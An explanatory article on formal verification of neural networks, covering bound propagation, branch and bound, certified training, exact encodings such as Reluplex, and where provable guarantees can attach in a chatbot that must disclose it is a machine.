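# Formal verification of neural networks and its use as a guarantee for language and dialogue systems

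## What a formal guarantee is and where it can attach in a dialogue system

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers were proving such properties of hardware, software and network protocols long before they did so for neural networks. Interest in verifying neural networks comes partly from the discovery, described in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), that even image classifiers with excellent test scores can misclassify an image they previously got right when someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to see.

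The same worry applies to dialogue systems such as chatbots. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) consider a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, as several proposed laws would require. Users can ask this in a nearly unlimited number of ways ("Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?"), so no test set contains them all. Whether anyone can prove that a chatbot will always recognise the question depends on which part of the chatbot the proof covers and which inputs "always" includes.

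### Networks as functions

A feedforward network is a function $N: \mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}^n$ that maps $m$ numbers to $n$ numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, $z_i = b_i + \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Verification work usually uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results go into the next layer, and the last layer often omits the nonlinear function. Training sets the weights $a_{ij}$ and the constants $b_i$. In a classifier, each of the $n$ outputs is a score for one class, and the system picks the class with the highest score.

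Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to read:

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

The last two terms always add up to $x_2$, and the first term adds the difference whenever $x_1$ is larger. This argument formally verifies that the network returns the larger of its two inputs for every pair of real numbers.

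Trained networks rarely look so tidy. Bollig sets beside it a network of the same shape with less friendly weights:

$$0.24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2) + 0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2) + 0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2) + 0.07$$

It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). At (−5, −5), none of the three weighted sums is positive, so every ReLU returns zero and the network outputs 0.07, although the maximum is −5. Someone who tried only the first three pairs would probably conclude, wrongly, that this network, too, computes the maximum to within about a quarter.

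### Specifications, robustness and verifiers

A specification is the statement to be proved. It has the form "for all $x$ in $S$, $N(x)$ satisfies $P$", where $S$ is a set of inputs and $P$ is a condition on the outputs. (Many authors call these the precondition and postcondition.) For Bollig's second network, let $P$ be "the output is within 0.25 of the larger input". If $S$ contains all pairs of numbers between −5 and 5, the specification is false, and (−5, −5) is a counterexample, meaning a point in $S$ whose output violates $P$. If $S$ contains only pairs of numbers between 0 and 2, the specification is true, because a little algebra shows that the error there never exceeds 0.23. The two specifications differ only in $S$, and a proof of the second covers only the inputs in its $S$.

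Testing checks only finitely many points of $S$. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that the untested part can be huge and can include inputs that occur often in use. A proof covers every point of $S$, but it requires someone to define $S$ and $P$ mathematically, which is often the harder part. Bollig remarks that we wouldn't need a network to find pictures of dogs if anyone could define precisely which pictures show one.

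In some applications the inputs are physical quantities and engineers can write the specification directly. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions from five measurements such as distance and angle. One of its specifications is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A single pixel, or a single coordinate of an encoded sentence, has no comparable meaning. For images and text, researchers have therefore mostly fallen back on robustness, the property that the network gives the same class to every point in a region around an input. With a box as the region, robustness around a point $\hat{x}$ reads:

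for all $x$ with $|x_j - \hat{x}_j| \le \varepsilon$ in every coordinate $j$, $N$ assigns $x$ the same class as $\hat{x}$.

This fits the general form, with the box as $S$ and "same class as $\hat{x}$" as $P$. The property is modest because it covers one neighbourhood at a time and requires only that the class stay the same, even if that class is wrong. Singh and colleagues note that a classifier that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust.

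A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. An answer of "unknown" is not evidence that the property is false, because the verifier may have run out of time, or it may have saved work by checking a larger set of outputs than the network can produce and found a violation among the extra ones.

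Soundness is the more important of the two properties for anyone who relies on the result. A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas a false claim of proof may go unnoticed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of the field's annual competition, which reflect this priority. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points. The penalty is useful in practice because programming errors can make a verifier unsound even when its method is sound, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) emphasises.

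### The parts of a dialogue system

Neural networks operate on numbers, so a dialogue system must first represent each word or sentence as a vector, called an embedding. A text encoder, itself a large trained network, computes a function $E$ from sentences to $\mathbb{R}^m$. A second network $N$ classifies the embedding, so the full sentence classifier is $N(E(s))$. Training tends to place sentences with similar meanings near one another, though only approximately. Most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any sentence. A proof about a box in that space therefore applies to the points in the box, but does not establish how many real sentences have embeddings there.

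A modern chatbot has several more parts around the encoder. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes them for NeMo Guardrails, a software library that adds checks around a language model. Input checks inspect the user's message before the model receives it. Further checks filter any documents the system retrieves, steer the conversation from turn to turn, and control the tools the model can call, such as a booking system or a database. Output checks inspect the reply before the user receives it.

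The filters are often neural networks themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the launch of the model Claude Fable 5 in June, described its classifiers as separate AI systems that stop the main model from responding to suspected misuse. Requests they flagged in areas such as cybersecurity went to a less capable model instead. In September, Anthropic released the next version in two forms, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as one model with different levels of safeguards. A theorem about such a filter would not apply to the unfiltered form.

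What anyone can prove about the filter also depends on how developers build it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for keeping an agent within its intended tasks, considers comparing the embedding of a request with stored examples, training a dedicated classifier, asking a language model, or combining retrieval with a language model. Its developers chose a language model with 30 billion parameters. Accuracy may well justify that choice, but the model's size probably rules out a proof. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, the largest text networks with a deterministic robustness proof have around a million parameters.

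The remaining part is the record of the conversation. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that assesses new connections to a power grid. Its program sends the language model the whole message history and the specifications of eleven tools, and the model can go through up to five rounds of tool calls. A guarantee over all inputs to the generating model would therefore have to cover every conversation that could have led up to the latest question, as well as the question itself.

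### Proofs, failure rates and run-time rules

When a proof over all inputs is out of reach, there are two weaker kinds of guarantee, and they give up different things.

One is a bound on the failure rate. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 wordings of the robot question at random from a stated source, and the chatbot recognises every one. If its true failure rate on that source were 0.1 percent or more, the probability of this result would be at most $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 percent. So the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. This works for a system of any size, because the tester doesn't need to look inside it. But a chatbot that meets this bound could still fail hundreds of times in a million conversations, and people trying to trip it up do not draw their wordings from the tester's source. The sample could also have been lucky, which is why Casadio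 and colleagues do not count probabilistic verification as sound.

The other is a rule enforced at run time. A program between the model and the outside world checks each message or action and lets through only what the rule permits. The proof is now about this program, which is small and which people wrote for the purpose. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that its checker admits a tool call only if a formal policy allows it. The model then cannot bring about a change that the policy forbids, however badly it behaves, provided that the checker works from true facts about the environment and no consequential call bypasses it. This kind of enforcement is good at preventing behaviour but poor at producing it. For example, a checker that blocked every message would prevent a chatbot from denying that it is a machine, but would also prevent it from disclosing that it is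 one.

### One question, five places

The robot question turns into a different claim at each place where a guarantee can attach.

For a small classifier $N$ that sorts incoming messages, the claim is that $N$ returns the class "asks whether this is a machine" for every vector in a given set of boxes in the embedding space. This is a specification that a verifier can try to prove outright. It doesn't cover whether the next user's wording will fall in one of the boxes, or what the chatbot replies after the message is classified.

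A claim that the language model discloses that it is a machine after every conversation ending with the user asking whether they are talking to a robot would come closest to what a regulator wants, since it would cover both recognizing the question and replying to it. Proving this is difficult partly because of the model's size. The proof would also require defining, in terms of the model's numerical inputs and outputs, which conversations end in that question and which replies count as disclosure, and there is no accepted definition of either. A claim about the failure rate over a stated source of conversations is still feasible.

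A checker can apply a rule to the text of the reply, such as "no reply asserts that the system is human". Because the checker applies this rule to every reply, it does not have to recognize whether the user asked if the system is human. However, the rule depends on translating the reply's wording into logic, which can miss what a reply implies. For example, "I'm Anna from the support team" does not state that the system is human, but most readers would take it to mean that. A stricter rule, requiring the reply to disclose that the system is not human whenever the user has asked, would again depend on recognizing the question.

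The question has to be reworded to apply to actions. For example, a rule could forbid a system that makes bookings by telephone from confirming a booking unless it has already told the other party that it is a machine. The policy language of Sankar and colleagues has an operator for this pattern, which is true when a matching event occurred earlier in the history. If the disclosure is a fixed message that the system logs when it sends it, the rule is exact, because both events are log entries and nobody has to interpret a sentence. The rule does not cover a caller who asks whether the system is a machine, gets a false answer and books nothing.

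A separate guarantee can cover the course of the dialogue if the designers keep an explicit state, such as "user has asked about identity". They can require that the only move out of this state is to send a fixed disclosure, then check every transition to prove that no path from the state avoids it, however long the conversation runs. The proof applies only once the system has entered the state, and that step depends on a classifier or a language model. Combined with a verified classifier, the proof would establish that the system discloses that it is a machine for every message whose embedding falls in one of the proved boxes. For messages outside the boxes there would be no proof, and designers would have to rely on the classifier's test results.

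## Bounding a network's outputs and splitting into cases

A classifier gives the same class to every point in a box if that class's score stays above every other score throughout the box. A verifier can check this by subtracting each rival score from the chosen one and trying to prove that the difference is always positive. Most specifications can similarly be checked by finding how high or low one number can go as the input ranges over a box. Computing that maximum or minimum exactly takes too long for all but fairly small networks, so the leading verifiers compute a limit that the number provably cannot cross. If the limit settles the question, they stop. Otherwise they split the problem into smaller cases and compute a limit for each.

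A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to follow every step:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad x \in [-1, 1]$$

The property to prove is that $y$ stays below 0.6. It holds because $y$ is zero up to $x = 0$, rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to zero at $x = 1$. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to prove the property without one.

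### Intervals and zonotopes

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. If a layer's inputs lie in a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, its weighted sums lie in a box with centre $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights, $b$ is the vector of added constants, and $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the box for the next layer. In the example, $x$ lies in [−1, 1] and $2x - 1$ in [−3, 1], so both ReLUs return values in [0, 1]. The upper bound of the first minus the lower bound of the second is 1, so this method proves only that $y \le 1$.

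This is loose because no single input produces both extremes. The first ReLU returns 1 only at $x = 1$, where the second also returns 1. An interval contains no information about which input produced which value, so the calculation has to allow for every combination.

Zonotopes keep some of this information. A zonotope represents each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared terms, $z = c + \sum_i g_i e_i$, where every $e_i$ can be anything in [−1, 1]. Neurons that share a term move together, and weighted sums stay exact. ReLU isn't linear, so the usual method encloses it between two parallel lines and adds a new term for the gap between them. With $x = e_1$, the example becomes:

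$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) = 0.125 + 0.5e_1 + 0.375e_3$$

Subtracting cancels $e_1$ and leaves $y = 0.125 + 0.25e_2 - 0.375e_3$, which is at most 0.75. CORA and PyRAT, two entrants in the competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on, use zonotopes.

Singh and colleagues treat such methods as cases of abstract interpretation, a general framework in which a program calculates with simple shapes that are guaranteed to contain all the actual values. More precise shapes generally take longer to compute with. The most successful verifiers use a shape made of a pair of linear bounds for each neuron, which is a good compromise between precision and speed.

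### Straight lines around a ReLU

Suppose a verifier already knows that a ReLU's input $z$ lies in $[l, u]$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it returns zero. Neither case needs any approximation. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

$$a z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

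The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $a$ between 0 and 1 keeps it under the graph. (The zonotope's two lines have to be parallel, which fixes its lower slope at $u/(u-l)$.)

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) use these lines to bound the whole network by working backwards from the output. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLUs. To get an upper bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is linear in that layer's weighted sums, which are linear in the previous layer of ReLUs, so the verifier can repeat the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. A linear function over a box reaches its largest value at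 a corner, and the verifier can find that value with one line of arithmetic.

The example has one layer, so one replacement is enough. The first ReLU gets its upper line, $(x + 1)/2$, and the second gets its lower line, $a(2x - 1)$:

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - a(2x-1) \;=\; (0.5 - 2a)\,x + 0.5 + a$$

Over [−1, 1] the right-hand side is at most $|0.5 - 2a| + 0.5 + a$. This bound is 1 at $a = 0$, no better than intervals, and 3 at $a = 1$. The best choice is $a = 0.25$, where the two occurrences of $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.75. The zonotope gives the same bound because its fixed slope for this neuron happens to be 0.25.

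A common rule of thumb picks slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. In the example the rule picks 0, which does not improve the bound. Xu and colleagues instead optimised the slopes by gradient steps, much as training optimises weights. These slopes are the "alpha" in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimisation early makes the bound less precise but keeps the verifier sound.

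No slope gives a bound below 0.75 in the example. A linear programming solver, which can use the lower lines of slope 0 and slope 1 at the same time, also gets 0.75. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beta-CROWN* that, for given values of $l$ and $u$, the best slopes always give exactly the linear programming bound. In deeper networks, optimizing the slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program, as Xu and colleagues pointed out, because a verifier can also use the slopes to tighten $l$ and $u$ for the hidden neurons, while the linear program takes those values as fixed.

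### Why deeper networks are harder to bound

The verifier computes the limits $l$ and $u$ of a hidden neuron by bounding that neuron as if it were the output. Any slack in these limits loosens the lines for that neuron, which in turn loosens the limits for the next layer.

The example shows this if one more layer applies a ReLU to $y$. The true range of $y$ is 0 to 0.5, so this ReLU would never change $y$. But the best linear bounds place $y$ between −0.5 and 0.75, so a verifier using them has to treat the neuron as unstable. The upper bound on the ReLU's output is then the line $0.6(y + 0.5)$, which allows an output of 0.3 when $y$ is 0, where the correct output is 0. The bounds for a following layer would start with that error and add their own.

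The relaxation also loosens faster than the ranges widen. The smallest region that the lines can enclose around an unstable ReLU is a triangle with area $-lu/2$, so doubling both $l$ and $u$ quadruples the area. Wider ranges also contain zero more often, which makes more neurons unstable.

### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem. Splitting the example's input range at $x = 0.5$ gives two easy cases. For $x$ in [−1, 0.5], the second ReLU returns zero and the first has the upper line $(x + 1)/3$, so $y \le 0.5$. For $x$ in [0.5, 1], both ReLUs return their inputs, so $y = x - (2x - 1) = 1 - x$, which is also at most 0.5. Both limits are below 0.6, which proves the property. Linear bounds are still needed after the split, because intervals would give a limit of 1 in the second case.

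Branch and bound applies the same idea repeatedly. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, bounds each one, deletes those it proves and splits the rest. It stops when the list is empty or when it finds an input that violates the property.

Splitting the input range works well when a network has few inputs, such as the five measurements of ACAS Xu. Image networks have thousands of inputs, and Xu and colleagues consider input splitting unworkable at that size. The alternative is to split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input. The ReLU then returns its input in one case and zero in the other, so neither case needs an approximation.

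Splitting on the sign of $2x - 1$ separates the same points as cutting at $x = 0.5$, but it gives the verifier a side condition, $2x - 1 \le 0$ or $2x - 1 \ge 0$, together with the original box [−1, 1]. Plain bound propagation cannot use this condition. In the first case, it sets the second ReLU to zero and gets $y \le (x+1)/2$. This bound reaches 1 at $x = 1$, a point that the condition excludes. In the second case, it gets an upper bound of 3. Both bounds are looser than the one for the unsplit problem.

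Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a multiple of the side condition to the bound. Wherever $2x - 1 \le 0$, the quantity $-\beta(2x - 1)$ is zero or positive for any $\beta \ge 0$. Adding it therefore keeps the bound valid in the first case:

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \beta(2x - 1)$$

This is the earlier formula with $\beta$ in place of $a$. The best $\beta$ is again 0.25, which gives 0.75. The second case also gives 0.75, with $\beta = 0.75$. A verifier can find these multipliers, the "beta" in α,β-CROWN, with the same gradient steps it uses for the slopes, and any permitted value also gives a sound bound.

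A limit of 0.75 is still not below 0.6, so the verifier has to split on the sign of the first ReLU's input as well. This makes four cases. In two of them the limit falls to 0.5, and in a third $y$ is zero. The fourth requires both $x \le 0$ and $2x - 1 \ge 0$, which is impossible. Without the side conditions, a verifier would compute a limit of 3 for this empty case and have no unstable neuron left to split, so it could never finish. With multipliers of $2t$ and $t + 1$ on the two conditions, the bound becomes $y \le -t$ for every $t \ge 0$. No $y$ satisfies all of these bounds, so the case is empty. Xu and colleagues had to call a linear programming solver to detect such cases. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with their multipliers is sound and complete without such a solver.

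### Graphics processors and the number of cases

Bound propagation, like running or training the network, consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors are built to do. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) used a graphics processor to prove the robustness of a network with 34 layers and a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. The cases in branch and bound are independent of one another, so a verifier can bound thousands of them in one batch. Linear programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel.

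This matters more than getting the tightest possible bound in each case. Wang and colleagues tested verifiers on a small image classifier, with 100 properties and a limit of one hour each. An older verifier that used linear programming averaged about 1,000 cases and 2,368 seconds per property. With the same rule for choosing splits, their own averaged about 510,000 cases and 226 seconds. (The older verifier's count is partly low because it ran out of time on 36 percent of the properties, against 6 percent for theirs.)

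Each split on a neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with $k$ unstable neurons can need $2^k$ cases. Even at that experiment's rate of roughly 2,250 cases per second, checking every case for 60 unstable neurons would take about 16 million years. Verifiers succeed on much larger networks only because they can usually prove a case long before splitting every unstable neuron.

The choice of neuron therefore makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues' basic rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. A second rule tests the most promising candidates by computing their bounds, which cut the average time from 226 to 118 seconds. Looser bounds make the search tree deeper, and each extra level can double the work.

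### Clipping the box

The example did not need four cases. The slack that remained after the first split came from the upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which the verifier had drawn for $x$ up to 1, although $x$ never exceeds 0.5 in the first case. Recomputing $l$ and $u$ for every neuron in every case would fix this, but *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this takes too much computation in large networks. Existing verifiers mostly computed these limits once, at the start, and kept them.

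Their cheaper method, relaxed clipping, uses the side conditions to shrink the box itself. Suppose a condition has the form $\sum_j a_j x_j + c \le 0$. For an input $x_i$ with $a_i > 0$, the new upper limit is

$$x_i \;\le\; \frac{-c - \sum_{j \ne i} \min(a_j x_j)}{a_i}$$

where each minimum is over the old box. A negative $a_i$ gives a lower limit in the same way. For $2x - 1 \le 0$ the formula gives $x \le 0.5$. The verifier then puts the smaller box into the linear bounds that it stored for each neuron, without going through the network again. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. In the two-neuron example it brings the limit down to 0.5 in both halves, so two cases are enough.

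The verifier can also derive conditions from the property. With slope 0, the bound on $y$ was $(x+1)/2$, which is below 0.6 for every $x$ below 0.2, so the verifier can cut the box to [0.2, 1]. On this smaller box, the first ReLU returns its input, and a lower slope of 0.5 for the second gives $y \le x - 0.5(2x - 1) = 0.5$. This proves the property without a split.

A condition can improve a bound even when it doesn't shrink the box. If two inputs each lie in [−1, 1] and the condition is $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, either input can still be as high as 1, so the box stays the same, but the maximum of $2x_1 + x_2$ falls from 3 to 1. Complete clipping finds such improvements by bounding a neuron directly over the part of the box that satisfies the condition. With one condition, the verifier only has to choose a single multiplier, and it can find the best one exactly by sorting a list of candidates. With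 several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Even when Zhou and colleagues limited a commercial linear programming solver to ten iterations, it took over 880 times as long as complete clipping to reach bounds of similar quality.

Clipping greatly reduces the number of cases, but its effect on total time varies. On a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, while the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because the extra work on each case took more time than was saved by having fewer cases. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on both benchmarks. The strongest evidence for complete clipping comes from three harder control tasks, which the verifier could not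 solve in three days without clipping. On one of them, only complete clipping succeeded within that limit. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN, which won that year's competition, includes both complete and relaxed clipping.

### Training networks that are easier to prove

Another way to get more proofs is to change the network. Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to bound. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always zero, but for $x$ in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1 and 1. A network whose weights are all zero computes the same function, and interval arithmetic bounds it exactly.

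Certified training pushes a network towards weights that are easy to bound. For each training example, the program propagates a box around the input through the network, usually with intervals. It then takes the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class, and adjusts the weights as if these were the network's actual scores. The resulting loss is at least as high as the loss at the worst point in the box. Adversarial training, the main alternative, searches the box for a damaging input and trains on what it finds. Its loss can be too low, since the search may miss something worse. Many recent methods combine the two, in the simplest case as a weighted average:

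$$\text{loss} = w \cdot \text{interval loss} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{adversarial loss}$$

Networks can be trained with intervals, the loosest bounds available, and then verified with much tighter ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training with tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse results. Earlier researchers attributed this to the tighter bounds making the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

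Certified training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with certified ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The certified networks had the same architecture and also learned to imitate the internal features of the adversarially trained ones, which improved their accuracy. The radius in the table is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

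| Radius | Training | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The last column covers only the first 500 test images because verifying the adversarially trained networks took so long. Their scores are near zero because the verifier could rarely prove their robustness within 600 seconds per image, even though they withstood attacks slightly more often than the certified networks did. In this comparison, certified training let the verifier prove robustness for more images but lowered ordinary accuracy by 7 points at the smaller radius and 23 at the larger one.

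At the larger radius, better verifiers could prove very few additional images robust. Accuracy under attack is a ceiling on the share of images that anyone can prove robust, and over the full test set De Palma's certified networks averaged 36.4 percent accuracy under attack, with 35.1 percent of images proved robust. Any large improvement has to come from training or from a different kind of network. SortNet, for example, uses a specialised architecture in place of ReLUs. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, it reaches 40.4 percent proved robust at this radius and 54.8 percent accuracy on unchanged images, while their own method, which trains ReLU networks, reaches 35.8 and 53.7 percent.

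Training methods have also improved less than the literature suggests. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four of them under the same procedure and compared the full range of trade-offs each can reach between accuracy and provability. The newer methods were clearly better at radius 2, but all four performed about equally well at radius 8, where plain interval training, the oldest, was among the best for anyone who puts ordinary accuracy first. The three also found that researchers in this area commonly choose their settings using results on the test images. Choosing settings on separate images instead made every method's trade-offs worse, so published figures probably understate how much accuracy is lost in exchange for provability.

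## Exact encodings, their cost, and what current verifiers can solve

Bound propagation starts with an approximation and refines it by splitting, while an older approach starts with an exact description of the network. The verifier writes the network, the input set and the negation of the property as one list of constraints, then searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

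### A ReLU as two cases or as a binary variable

Take the two-neuron network again, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ with $x$ in [−1, 1], and the property that $y$ stays below 0.6. Give each ReLU two variables, $b$ for the number that goes in and $f$ for the number that comes out. Most of the constraints are then linear:

$$b_1 = x, \quad b_2 = 2x - 1, \quad y = f_1 - f_2, \quad -1 \le x \le 1, \quad y \ge 0.6$$

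The link between each $b$ and its $f$ is not linear. It has two cases:

$$(b \ge 0 \text{ and } f = b) \quad \text{or} \quad (b \le 0 \text{ and } f = 0)$$

A linear programming solver can handle any number of linear constraints joined by "and", but not constraints joined by "or". An SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be made true, also accepts "or". It works through the resulting cases, and their number can again double with each ReLU.

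The mixed-integer form replaces the "or" with a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. If $b$ lies in $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, four linear constraints are enough:

$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le u\,\delta, \qquad f \le b - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $f = b$ and $b \ge 0$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $f = 0$ and $b \le 0$. Only unstable neurons need a binary variable, since the others have just one case.

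An integer programming solver begins by letting every $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. The last two constraints then cap $f$ at $u(b-l)/(u-l)$, which is the upper line of the linear relaxation, so the solver gets the same limit of 0.75. It reaches this limit at $x = 0.5$ with $\delta_1 = 0.75$. Because $\delta_1$ must be 0 or 1, the solver splits on it. With $\delta_1 = 0$, the first ReLU returns zero and $y$ cannot exceed 0. With $\delta_1 = 1$, it returns $x$ and $y$ cannot exceed 0.5. This proves the property, since $y$ cannot reach 0.6 in either case.

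### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) designed *Reluplex* to avoid most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a value and keeps all the equations true while it adjusts variables that are outside their limits. Reluplex also lets an $f$ temporarily have a value that doesn't match its $b$, and corrects the mismatch later.

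Their worked example is the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero:

| Step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise $y$ to its lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore $y = f_1 + f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
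| Repair the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore $b_1 = x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore $b_2 = -x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row satisfies every constraint, including the second ReLU, so the answer is yes, and the algorithm found it without splitting.

When there is no solution, simplex eventually reaches a variable that is outside its limits and cannot be brought back within them, because every variable it depends on is already at its own limit. Repairs to ReLUs can also continue without producing an answer, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five. It also keeps tightening the limits on every variable, which often shows that a ReLU can only be in one of its two cases. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was enough to determine the cases of all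 the others. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but already follows from the first five, the algorithm undoes the last three at once.

The Reluplex paper tested its solver on ACAS Xu, whose developers were considering 45 small networks, less than 3 megabytes in total, as a replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. On eight simple problems with a limit of four hours each, the general SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, two others solved two each, and the commercial solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

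The safety properties took longer. For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved that they never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft straight ahead. This took an average of 11 minutes per network for one kind and 5 minutes for the other. A property about distant, slow aircraft took an average of 2.7 hours on each of 41 networks and timed out on four more. Another property took 50 hours on a single network. One property was false for 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property did not allow for.

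These networks are now easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 questions built from the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. These include the questions on which Reluplex ran out of time. Marabou has since replaced Reluplex, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) says it began as a from-scratch re-implementation of the same procedure.

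### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. More exactly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a specification has a counterexample. It is in NP because a "yes" has short evidence, a list of which case each ReLU is in, that one linear program can check. It is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can also be rewritten as a problem of this kind. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

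The usual way to show this is to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. Each clause becomes one ReLU, in this case

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - q - (1 - r)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - p - q)$$

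For inputs of 0 and 1, each clause's ReLU is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the formula is satisfied when the ReLUs add up to zero.

The construction must also rule out fractional inputs, because setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause ReLU zero, whatever the formula. The two-neuron network from above detects them, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The construction includes one copy of this network for each variable and requires the copies' outputs to sum to zero as well. The specification "no input makes both sums zero" then has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be satisfied. For $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the network has a single hidden layer with $2v + c$ ReLUs, so the hardness doesn't depend on depth.

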